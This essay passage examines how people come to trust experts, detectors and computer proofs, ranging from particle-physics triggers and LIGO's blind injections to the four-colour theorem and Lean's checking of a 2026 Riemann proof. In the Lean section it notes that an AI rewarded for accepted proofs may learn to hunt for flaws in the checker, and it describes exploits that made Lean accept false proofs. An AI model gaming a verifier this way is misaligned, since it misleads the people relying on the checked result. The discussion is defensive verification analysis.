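Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. He cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies did. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot,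 and it makes agreement within the field weaker evidence.

Agreement can be worth nothing even when everyone is honest. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but counting them adds nothing to the evidence. He shows this with Bayes' rule. The support that expert X's belief gives to a hypothesis *H* depends on the ratio

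*P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).*

When a second expert, Y, agrees, this is multiplied by another ratio:

*P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).*

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose that X accepts 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 20 per cent of false ones, so that the first ratio is 4. A layperson who starts at even odds should become 80 per cent confident in *H* when X accepts it. If Y has the same record and works independently, Y's agreement should raise her confidence to 94 per cent. If Y copies all of X's beliefs, she should stay at 80 per cent. The same is true if Y copies only 40 per cent of them, provided that Y is no more likely to copy the true ones than the false ones. The same calculation applies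 to machines. Running a program a second time will catch a random hardware fault but not a bug, because the bug will produce the same wrong answer.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but a layperson who can't tell which answers in astronomy are right can't easily tell how often an astronomer has been right. His solution is that a layperson may later be able to check a claim that she can't check now. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only a specialist could work out whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. Someone who checks many such predictions can conclude that astronomers have a method that works, even if she can't predict an eclipse herself.

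An expert who is repeatedly right when there are many possible answers, like a doctor who picks the right medicine out of thousands, is unlikely to be guessing. A layperson can also extend some trust to the people whom such an expert has trained or recommends.

Goldman admits that judging experts by their records often fails in practice, since a juror cannot look up the records of two rival witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up the problem, and there may be no good way to choose when neither expert has a record that a layperson can check. A good record also supports an expert only on similar questions. An astronomer's success in predicting eclipses is a reason to trust her about the next eclipse, but a much weaker reason to trust her about the origin of the universe.

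Of the five sources, track record is the easiest to apply to an instrument or a program. People can also build a machine's record by testing it on cases whose answers they already know.

### Triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists need such a record because their equipment discards most of the data. Bunches of protons cross inside CMS, one of the Large Hadron Collider's main detectors, at a nominal rate of 40 million times a second. No computer system could store all the data, so an automatic filter, the Level-1 trigger, discards 399 of every 400 events. It keeps 100,000 events a second and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). A second filter, in software, then discards most of those 100,000. Nobody can recover a rejected event, so if the trigger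 systematically rejected the traces of a new particle, the stored data would not show it.

Physicists therefore measure how often the trigger keeps events that it should keep. A Z boson, a well-understood particle, can decay into two muons. When one muon is enough to make the trigger store the event, physicists can check whether the other would have been enough by itself. If it would have been in 95 cases out of 100, the trigger's efficiency for such muons is about 95 per cent. Physicists then restrict their searches to the range where efficiency is high. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search for new heavy particles that decay into two jets (sprays of particles). The search uses only events in which the jets' combined mass is above 1,455 GeV, because the triggers miss practically no such events.

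CMS also stores a random sample of events, which physicists call "zero bias" data. The sample shows what the trigger usually discards, but it can't show that the trigger never discards anything important. If a new particle appeared once in a trillion events, a random sample of a million would almost certainly not contain it.

Ordinary triggers select events that physicists have thought of in advance, such as those with a very energetic muon. Since 2024 CMS has also used two machine-learning triggers that select unusual events of any kind. Its engineers trained both on zero bias data:

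- **AXOL1TL** takes up to 19 roughly measured objects, such as muons and jets, and runs in about 50 nanoseconds, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). It is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs common events well and strange ones badly. In the 2025 version, as Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, explains, an event's score is the sum of the squared differences between the input and the reconstruction.
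- **CICADA** works on the energy deposits in the detector before other electronics have grouped them into objects, treating them as an image of 18 by 14 pixels. It takes about 100 nanoseconds. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes it as better than AXOL1TL at picking out events with many low-energy particles.

Together they selected more than four billion events in 2024, though other triggers would have kept many of these anyway. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector, now has a similar trigger called GELATO. In May 2026 its hardware stage was accepting one event a second, against a target of 500, and its software stage was accepting one every ten seconds, against a target of 10 a second.

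A filter for events that nobody has imagined is hard to test, so CMS physicists use known particles as stand-ins. The Z boson and the J/ψ stand out clearly among the events that AXOL1TL selects, although nobody trained the network to find either. Vami writes that such a method is "only convincing if it can find something known to be there". To test a related method that searches stored data, CMS physicists treated the top quark as the unknown. A classifier given unlabelled data isolated a group of jets with a mass of about 173 GeV, three cores and a b quark inside, which is the pattern a top quark produces.

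The physicists also added simulated signals of various strengths to simulated data and repeated the whole analysis. All five anomaly-detection methods they tried beat a plain search for pairs of jets, but none matched a search designed for the particular signal. When they applied the methods to real collisions, they found no significant excess.

The same tests show that a method that works on one kind of signal can fail on another. Compared with using no filter, a conventional filter for jets with two cores improved the search for a simulated particle that produces such jets, but worsened the search for a particle that produces jets with three cores. Rediscovering the top quark is good evidence that a method can find similar particles, but a new particle may not resemble any that were tested.

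### The "Big Dog"

The physicists who set up these collider tests knew what was in the data. In September 2010 the gravitational-wave observatories LIGO, in the United States, and Virgo, in Italy, ran a test that also covered the people analysing the data. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that change the distances between a detector's mirrors. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that a small team moved the mirrors to imitate a passing wave and did not tell the analysts.

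The fake wave looked like the signal of a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. The analysts found it, nicknamed it the "Big Dog", and estimated that noise would produce something as convincing only once in about 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery. According to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!*, the managers revealed that the signal was fake only after the collaboration had approved the paper.

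The analysts had known that the signal might be fake. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* has a first-hand account of people working as hard as they ever had on what could turn out to be a joke. The test would have been weaker if they had been sure a fake was coming, because they might have kept looking until they found one. In 2007 the LIGO Scientific Collaboration planned to draw the number of fakes at random, with an average of one. That gave a 37 per cent chance of no fake, 37 per cent of one and 18 per cent of two. The secrecy still depended on trust, since any member willing to break the rules could find traces of an injection in the records.

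In an earlier round, an automatic data-quality rule vetoed a planted signal that coincided with strong ground vibrations at the Livingston detector in Louisiana, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010). The analysts judged that they would probably have pursued the candidate anyway and ruled out the vibrations as its cause. Without the planted signal, they might not have learned that the rule could reject a good candidate.

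A planted signal tests whether a search misses real events. To find out how often the search reports false ones, analysts need data they know contain no signal, which they make by shifting one detector's recording several seconds against another's. A real wave reaches all the detectors within a few hundredths of a second, so any match in the shifted data must be a coincidence. Analysts counted such coincidences to estimate the Big Dog's false-alarm rate of once in 7,000 years.

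Both kinds of test are useful for any checker whose workings people can't follow, including a program that checks proofs. People can give it true claims to see how many it rejects, and false ones to see how many it passes. The number of cases matters a great deal. A search that finds only half of all signals has an even chance of finding a single planted one, so the Big Dog alone says little about how many signals LIGO would miss. If a checker rejects all of *n* planted false claims, then with 95 per cent confidence its false-pass rate *f*, the probability that it accepts a false claim, is below the value at which

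*(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05,*

or roughly 3/*n*. It takes about 300 planted false claims, all rejected, to support a false-pass rate of one in a hundred, and about three million to support one in a million. Even then, the result holds only for false claims like the planted ones. A program that rejects 300 crude errors may still pass a subtle one.

The people who plant the cases can also make mistakes. The Big Dog team generated its signal with an old program that reversed the sign of the wave in one detector's data. Planting fakes also makes every later discovery depend on an auxiliary hypothesis, that nobody planted the signal. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave, on 14 September 2015, its staff immediately checked for an injection and found no trace of one. They had not yet finished the software for making injections. Evans (2015) also considered "rogue injections", including swapped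 data files, malicious changes to the control software and extra hardware hidden in the detector.

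## Is a proof that only a computer has read still a proof?

The question of whether to rely on unchecked results came up in mathematics in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used 1,200 hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. By this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, provided each country is in one piece. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, and philosophers soon disagreed about what kind of knowledge the proof gave.

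### How the four-colour proof works

Appel and Haken explained their method in *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (Scientific American, 1977). They assume that some maps need five colours and consider one with the fewest countries, so any smaller map needs at most four. They then show that this map cannot exist.

The plan came from Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. He showed that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. Suppose that, in the smallest map needing five colours, this country has three neighbours. The rest of the map can be coloured with four colours because it is a smaller map. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the remaining country, so the whole map needs only four colours, contradicting the assumption that it needs five.

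Four neighbours take more work, because they may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order. We mark the red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it through red and green countries only. If the green neighbour is not marked, we swap red and green in all the marked countries, which frees red for the blank country. If it is marked, a chain of red and green countries separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the chain, which frees blue.

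With five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and the first can spoil the second. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours by a long list of larger groups of countries, which they called configurations. The list had to have two properties:

- It is *unavoidable*: every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration on the list.
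- Every configuration on it is *reducible*: a four-colouring of a smaller map can always be turned into a four-colouring of any map that contains the configuration.

A smallest five-colour map would have to contain one of these configurations, and no such map can.

To show that a list is unavoidable, they gave each country with *k* neighbours a "charge" of 6 − *k*. In a map with *F* countries, *E* borders and *V* corners, where three countries meet at every corner, 3*V* = 2*E*, and Euler's formula gives *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. The total charge is therefore

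*6F − 2E = 12.*

Next they moved charge between neighbouring countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. A list of all the arrangements in which that can happen is called unavoidable, because the map must contain at least one of them.

In a simple version, every country with five neighbours gives a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour that has seven or more. (Kempe had already dealt with maps that contain a country with fewer than five neighbours.) A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if it borders a country with five or six. A country with seven neighbours can become positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and then two of those six border each other. Countries with eight or more neighbours never receive enough charge to become positive. Every other map therefore contains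 a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

Neither of those pairs is reducible, so the real proof needed more elaborate rules. Appel and Haken modified their rules about 500 times and analysed some 10,000 arrangements by hand. The final proof used 1,482 configurations, each surrounded by a ring of at most 14 countries. A program tested whether each colouring of the ring could be extended to the countries inside, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 can require about 20 million cases, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*.

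The referees checked the charge argument from Appel and Haken's notes and the reducibility calculations with an independent program. Appel later recalled that in a Berkeley audience in 1977, people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct. The younger group had some reason for doubt, because in the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found an error in the charge argument, which had been done by hand. Appel and Haken maintained that the error did not affect the result.

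### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could not accept this proof without changing what they meant by "proof". Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his reasoning, which comes down to four steps:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is surveyable: a person can read it through and judge it.
2. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
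3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer, and their trust rests on empirical evidence about machines and programs.
4. The four-colour theorem is therefore the first mathematical proposition that people know *a posteriori*, from experience, and not *a priori*, by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now included experiments and had empirical content, and that its theorems were no longer more certain than the findings of natural science could be.

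Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko's use of "surveyable" shifts between taking in a proof at a glance and checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from Bassler (2006) between *global* surveyability, which is grasping why the steps are enough to prove the theorem, and *local* surveyability, which is being able to check each step. The four-colour proof is globally surveyable, because a reader can see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem without checking any of them. It lacks only local surveyability, and some proofs by hand lack that too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills thousands of journal pages by about a hundred authors, so most mathematicians who use the theorem rely on other people's checking, as Hardwig's physicists do.

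Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that a computer produces. Worries about mistakes concern whether the proof is correct. Kempe's argument supports Teller. It was short enough to survey and convinced its readers for eleven years, but it was not a proof because one step did not follow. Whether a text is a proof depends on whether its steps follow, and reading it is one way to check them.

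Step 1 is therefore wrong as a definition, but that does not refute steps 3 and 4, which are about how people know the theorem is true. In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that this knowledge is partly empirical but denied that its being so was new. Someone who does a long multiplication on paper also trusts that she has copied the digits correctly and that the ink has not changed. They held that mathematicians relied on empirical evidence whenever they calculated, long before computers.

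Dag Prawitz (2008) agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but did not think this made it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. That seems right, and it undermines Tymoczko's claim about certainty, since evidence can be empirical and still be very strong.

### Burge on relying on a computer

Tyler Burge rejected step 4. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning infers a theorem from it without first testing her memory. Her paper does not include the premise "my memory is reliable". Burge concluded that people are entitled to believe what they seem to remember unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that relying on memory does not turn reasoning into an experiment.

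Burge had already extended this idea from memory to other people. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains his view that hearing a claim from someone can work as memory does in a deduction, passing the claim on without becoming part of its justification. In 1998 he applied the idea to computers. Tymoczko thought that anyone who believes the four-colour theorem needs the premise that carefully written programs give true results, which only experience can support. Burge replied that Appel and Haken's program carried out their own reasoning for them, so they could accept its output as they would accept a memory or a colleague's word. He held that their warrant was a priori, although evidence of a malfunction would have defeated it.

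Burge did not extend this to every reliable source. A thermometer, for example, gives information but does not reason. He also imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius is nearly always right, people have good inductive grounds for believing him, but not the a priori warrant they have for a process they understand.

Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply this to modern AI. They imagine a neural network that classifies maps as four-colourable or not and has never been wrong. They put it in the same position as the genius, because its users do not know what procedure it follows. But if an opaque system writes out a full proof, and a program whose procedure people understand checks every line, they think people gain a priori knowledge of the theorem, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. (They wrongly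 describe Appel and Haken's program as colouring 1,834 maps, when it tested configurations for reducibility. Their argument only needs the program's users to have understood what it was doing.)

Burge is right that the proof contains no premise about computers, but his argument is less useful for deciding how confident to be in the result. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, while calculating with twin primes, traced a wrong answer to a flaw in the Pentium processor's division circuit. Before that, users of the chip had no particular reason to doubt it, so on Burge's account they were entitled to believe its results, including the wrong ones. Burge can accept this, because he never said the entitlement was infallible. He and Tymoczko disagree about whether people need evidence that a machine is reliable before believing its results, or may believe them unless they have evidence that it is unreliable.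 On either view, evidence about the machine affects how confident they should be, and they have to test the machine to get it.

### When referees could not certify a proof

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers make when they stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long mathematical text and, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), three major pieces of computer code. The full proof appeared only in 2006. The referees had struggled to verify the computer part and never certified the whole proof.

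In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, in which software checks every inference back to the axioms of mathematics. Translating an ordinary proof into this form takes a lot of work, and Flyspeck grew into a large international collaboration. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports the result. Its main statement, which an ordinary processor can verify in about five hours, reduces the conjecture to three heavy computations. The team used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, so they also had to check that statements proved in one meant the same in the other.

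Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. He began in 2000 with part of the code from a simpler version of the original computer proof, published in the 1990s by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, which needed only 633 configurations. He proved that this code met its specification, then realised that the specification itself might be wrong, so he formalised the entire theorem. He thought that running the original program again would have been weak evidence, since the most common source of error is the programmer.

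Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, provided a different kind of check by using another list, of 2,822 configurations, all of which pass the most mechanical test for reducibility. An error in one entry of Appel and Haken's list would not carry over to his proof.

Formal proofs answer part of Tymoczko's objection. They are usually even longer than the originals and no easier to survey, but the program that checks them is much shorter, and people can examine it and test it on many other proofs.

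### The number 7,825

The mathematicians who proved the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture worked out the main argument and used computers to check the cases. In the next example, the computer produced almost the whole argument.

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

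One half of the theorem is much easier to check than the other. For 7,824, a computer can verify a successful colouring in a second. For 7,825, the theorem claims that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings fail, and 2⁷⁸²⁵ is a number with 2,356 digits.

The computation also showed what goes wrong at 7,825. The two colours are interchangeable, so nothing is lost by making 2,520 red. In every successful colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are then red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. But

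*5180² + 5865² = 7825²* and *625² + 7800² = 7825²,*

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can check the two sums on paper. The hard part is the claim that every successful colouring gives those four numbers those colours.

Heule and colleagues split the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The program wrote out a proof for each case, and together the proofs took up almost 200 terabytes. That was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they divided the problem and lets anyone regenerate the full proof.

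Checking a line of the proof takes very little intelligence. The checker starts with a list of constraints, two for each triple: its numbers are not all red, and they are not all blue. Each line of the proof usually adds a constraint that follows from the earlier ones. A line might say that 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 are not all red. To test it, the checker assumes that they are all red and follows the consequences:

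- 9 and 12 are red, so 15 must be blue.
- 12 and 16 are red, so 20 must be blue.
- 15 and 20 are blue, so 25 must be red.
- 7, 24 and 25 are now all red, but they form a triple.

The assumption led to a contradiction, so the checker accepts the line and can use it to test later ones. At the last line, the constraints contradict each other without any assumption, so no colouring works.

Some lines rely on a looser rule, which allows a constraint that does not follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding it cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. "2,520 is red" is such a constraint. It excludes half of all colourings, but swapping red and blue in any successful colouring where 2,520 is blue gives a successful colouring where it is red.

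This certificate saves little computing time, although certificates are meant to make answers easier to check than to find. Finding the proof took about 35,000 processor hours, while regenerating it takes about 13,000 and checking it another 16,000. The certificate's main advantage is that the checker can be much simpler than the program that found the proof. That program needed complicated rules for splitting up the cases, which Heule and colleagues tuned by hand. If a bug in it produces a line that does not follow, a correct checker will reject the line.

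### The theorem and the run

The theorem that no colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 avoids a triple in one colour is easy to confuse with the claim that this checking program accepts this file. The theorem is not about computers and would be true even if nobody had built one. The claim about the program is a prediction about what machines will do, and people would refute it if they ran the program on the file and it repeatedly reported a bad line. In Popper's terms, "the screen shows an error at line 500" is a basic statement that contradicts the prediction.

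Refuting the prediction would not refute the theorem, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof file. Confirming the prediction establishes the theorem only if the checker is correct, the computer carried out its instructions properly, and the original list of constraints describes the problem correctly. These are auxiliary hypotheses, and people can test each of them separately. Heule and colleagues generated the constraints with a 19-line program, which a person can read. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that its developers had formally proved correct. They regenerated the proof with another solver and ran all million cases through their checker, which accepted every one and took 2,608 days of processor time.

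Tymoczko was right that the claim about the computer run is empirical, and that most people who believe such a theorem do so because of one. It does not follow that mathematics has empirical content. Someone who learns from a pocket calculator that 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652 has relied on experience, but the equation is not about calculators.

Appel made a related point in 1984, when he proposed the term "easily replicable proof". A reader who doubts a calculation can write her own program and compare the results. For the Pythagorean triples, she can pick one of the million cases at random, regenerate its proof and check it, which takes about two minutes on average. She is unlikely to find a rare error that way, though. If exactly one of the million cases were bad, she would have to check 950,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

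## What does a proof checker establish, and how can it be wrong?

The program that checked the Pythagorean triples could handle only problems written as a long list of either-or constraints. A proof assistant can check proofs from almost any part of mathematics, because people write the theorems and the proofs in the same formal language. Alpöge used Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking software. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops it. Mathlib, Lean's main library, holds definitions and theorems that others can build on.

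When Lean accepts a proof, the user learns that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the software and the computer worked correctly. In July 2026, a software fault led Lean to accept an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture, and a second checker accepted it too. How far we can trust Lean's acceptance of the Riemann proof four months later depends on what went wrong in July and what the developers have changed since.

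### Propositions as types

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a function that doubles numbers has the type Nat → Nat. A computer can work out types by simple rules. For example, if *f* has type A → B and *x* has type A, then *f* applied to *x* has type B. If *x* has some other type, Lean rejects the expression.

In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "there is a number with this property" consists of a number and a proof that it has the property. To check a proof, Lean computes the type of the expression and compares it with the theorem.

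Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) :
    (∃ a, m = 2 * a) → (∃ b, n = 2 * b) → (∃ c, m + n = 2 * c) :=
  fun ⟨a, ha⟩ ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the first two lines state that if *m* is twice some number and *n* is twice some number, then so is *m* + *n*. The last line is the proof, and it works as follows:

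1. `fun` introduces a function with two inputs, a proof that *m* is even and a proof that *n* is even. Each input is a pair. The first consists of a number *a* and a proof `ha` that *m* = 2*a*, and the second of a number *b* and a proof `hb` that *n* = 2*b*.
2. The function has to return a pair that proves *m* + *n* is even. The number in this pair is *a* + *b*.
3. The other half of the pair has to prove that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). The instruction `rw` ("rewrite") replaces *m* by 2*a* and *n* by 2*b*, then uses a library theorem, `Nat.mul_add`, to expand the right-hand side. Both sides are now 2*a* + 2*b*.

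Given proofs that 6 = 2 × 3 and 10 = 2 × 5, the function returns the number 8 and a proof that 6 + 10 = 2 × 8. If the author had typed *a* + *a* instead of *a* + *b*, the rewriting would have ended with 2*a* + 2*b* on one side and 2*a* + 2*a* on the other, and Lean would have reported an error.

`rw` is a tactic, a small program that builds part of a proof. Some tactics do much more than `rw`. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives three proofs that "p and q" implies "q and p". One splits the goal into two parts, another writes the proof directly as a function, and the last relies entirely on an automatic tactic called `grind`. Users don't have to trust any tactic, because Lean checks the expression it produces.

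Lean's kernel does this checking. It works out types, carries out computations inside expressions, tests whether two expressions are the same by definition, and checks the definitions of new types. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the developers keep the kernel small and its language minimal to make the whole system more trustworthy. Because the kernel will reject a bad expression, a bug in the `grind` tactic can only waste the user's time, but a bug in the kernel itself can let a false theorem through.

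### What the user still has to trust

Lean's editor shows a double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. That is enough for everyday work, but the proof may rest on something unfinished in another file. The user can therefore ask Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, three of them are standard and harmless:

- propositions that imply each other are equal;
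- a function can pick an element from any type that has one;
- when a user groups objects into classes, equivalent objects land in the same class.

Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats it as an extra axiom. Native evaluation also adds an axiom. Lean compiles a long calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as given, so the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the danger with a tiny false proof that exploits a bug outside the kernel. The list of axioms for that proof had a fourth entry, which revealed the trick.

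Lean's developers distinguish "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. They class AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Even an AI system that intends no harm may have learned to look for flaws in the checker as well as for proofs, if its training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted.

A Lean file is also a program, and building it can run any code its author has put there, including code that interferes with the checking. For high-risk cases the developers recommend a tool called comparator:

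1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, called the challenge.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the submitted code should not be able to get out of.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the submitted theorem matches the challenge and runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.

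In May 2025, the Lean user Jason Rute (2025) had asked for a tool that would match theorems to a reference statement in this way. He thought a failure of such a tool should shock people as much as a bug in the kernel would.

Even a user who follows all of this still depends on several auxiliary hypotheses:

- Lean's axioms and rules do not lead to a contradiction.
- At least one of the kernels has no bug that the proof exploits.
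- The compiler translated that kernel correctly into machine code.
- The computer carried out the code correctly.
- Comparator and its sandbox worked.
- The statement in the challenge file means what people think it means.

People can test most of these by repeating the check with different software on different machines, but that won't show whether the statement means what readers think it means. A correct checker will not accept a contradiction. As *Adversarial inputs* points out, though, it will accept logically sound definitions designed to fool a human reader.

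### How people checked the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published his proof with a four-page note on how he had found it. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he started in earnest on 6 October, made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several mathematical methods, and had a more general result the next day. He set the direction of the research, but Claude proposed important ideas for combining the methods, some of which lie outside his field. The code runs to 17,374,215 lines. (Some news reports also give a figure of 250,000 pages. That was a joke, for which Alpöge apologised, as International Business Times reported.)

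The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed it. The full text is in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

The communities used four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the proof appeared. He wrote *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. He wanted to explain what people should find out before they call a theorem correct because somebody checked it in Lean. The joint statement answers his questions for the Riemann proof:

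1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* Alpöge did not write it. He used the definition in Mathlib, which comes from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Members of the community wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement. Comparator and a second tool both found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
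4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?* Several checkers accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of the checks. These are the main results as they stood on 22 November:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's own checker, written in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files one by one; Sutherland's run on the full export was unfinished |
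| nanoda | Independent kernel, written in Rust | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | New kernel, written in Lean, with a proof of consistency | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche | Accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Kernel written in Lean that closely follows the official one | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

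The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log still showed the official kernel's run in progress a day later, along with an end-to-end check. Someone else may have finished sooner, or the statement may refer to the file-by-file check. The discrepancy matters little, since other kernels had accepted the full export by then.

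Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, Techno-Science reported. Another rebuild, on a machine without a network connection, reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export exactly, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The matching files make a hardware fault or tampering on one person's machine very unlikely, but rerunning the same program can't reveal a bug in a kernel.

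The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Sutherland checked this result too. He compared five main theorems with their intended statements and found that all five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof does not cover the many other L-functions for which mathematicians have conjectured the same property.

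Sutherland told Scientific American that the probability of something being wrong was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. By December, no journal had published a full account of the proof for human readers, so confidence in it still came mainly from the checkers.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The same kind of evidence had misled people in July. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted the proof.

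A disproof of the Collatz conjecture could be valid even if it named no number that people could test. The sequence from some starting number might fail to reach 1 because it enters a loop, and anyone could check that by following the loop. But the sequence might also keep growing forever, and calculating any finite number of terms would not show that. Showing it would take a proof, which people might have to rely on a machine to check.

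Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan found that the core of Kumar's file was a short proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proofs. Anything follows from a contradiction, so once a kernel accepts a proof of `False`, anyone can use that proof to get any statement accepted. The file therefore gave no evidence about the Collatz conjecture. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

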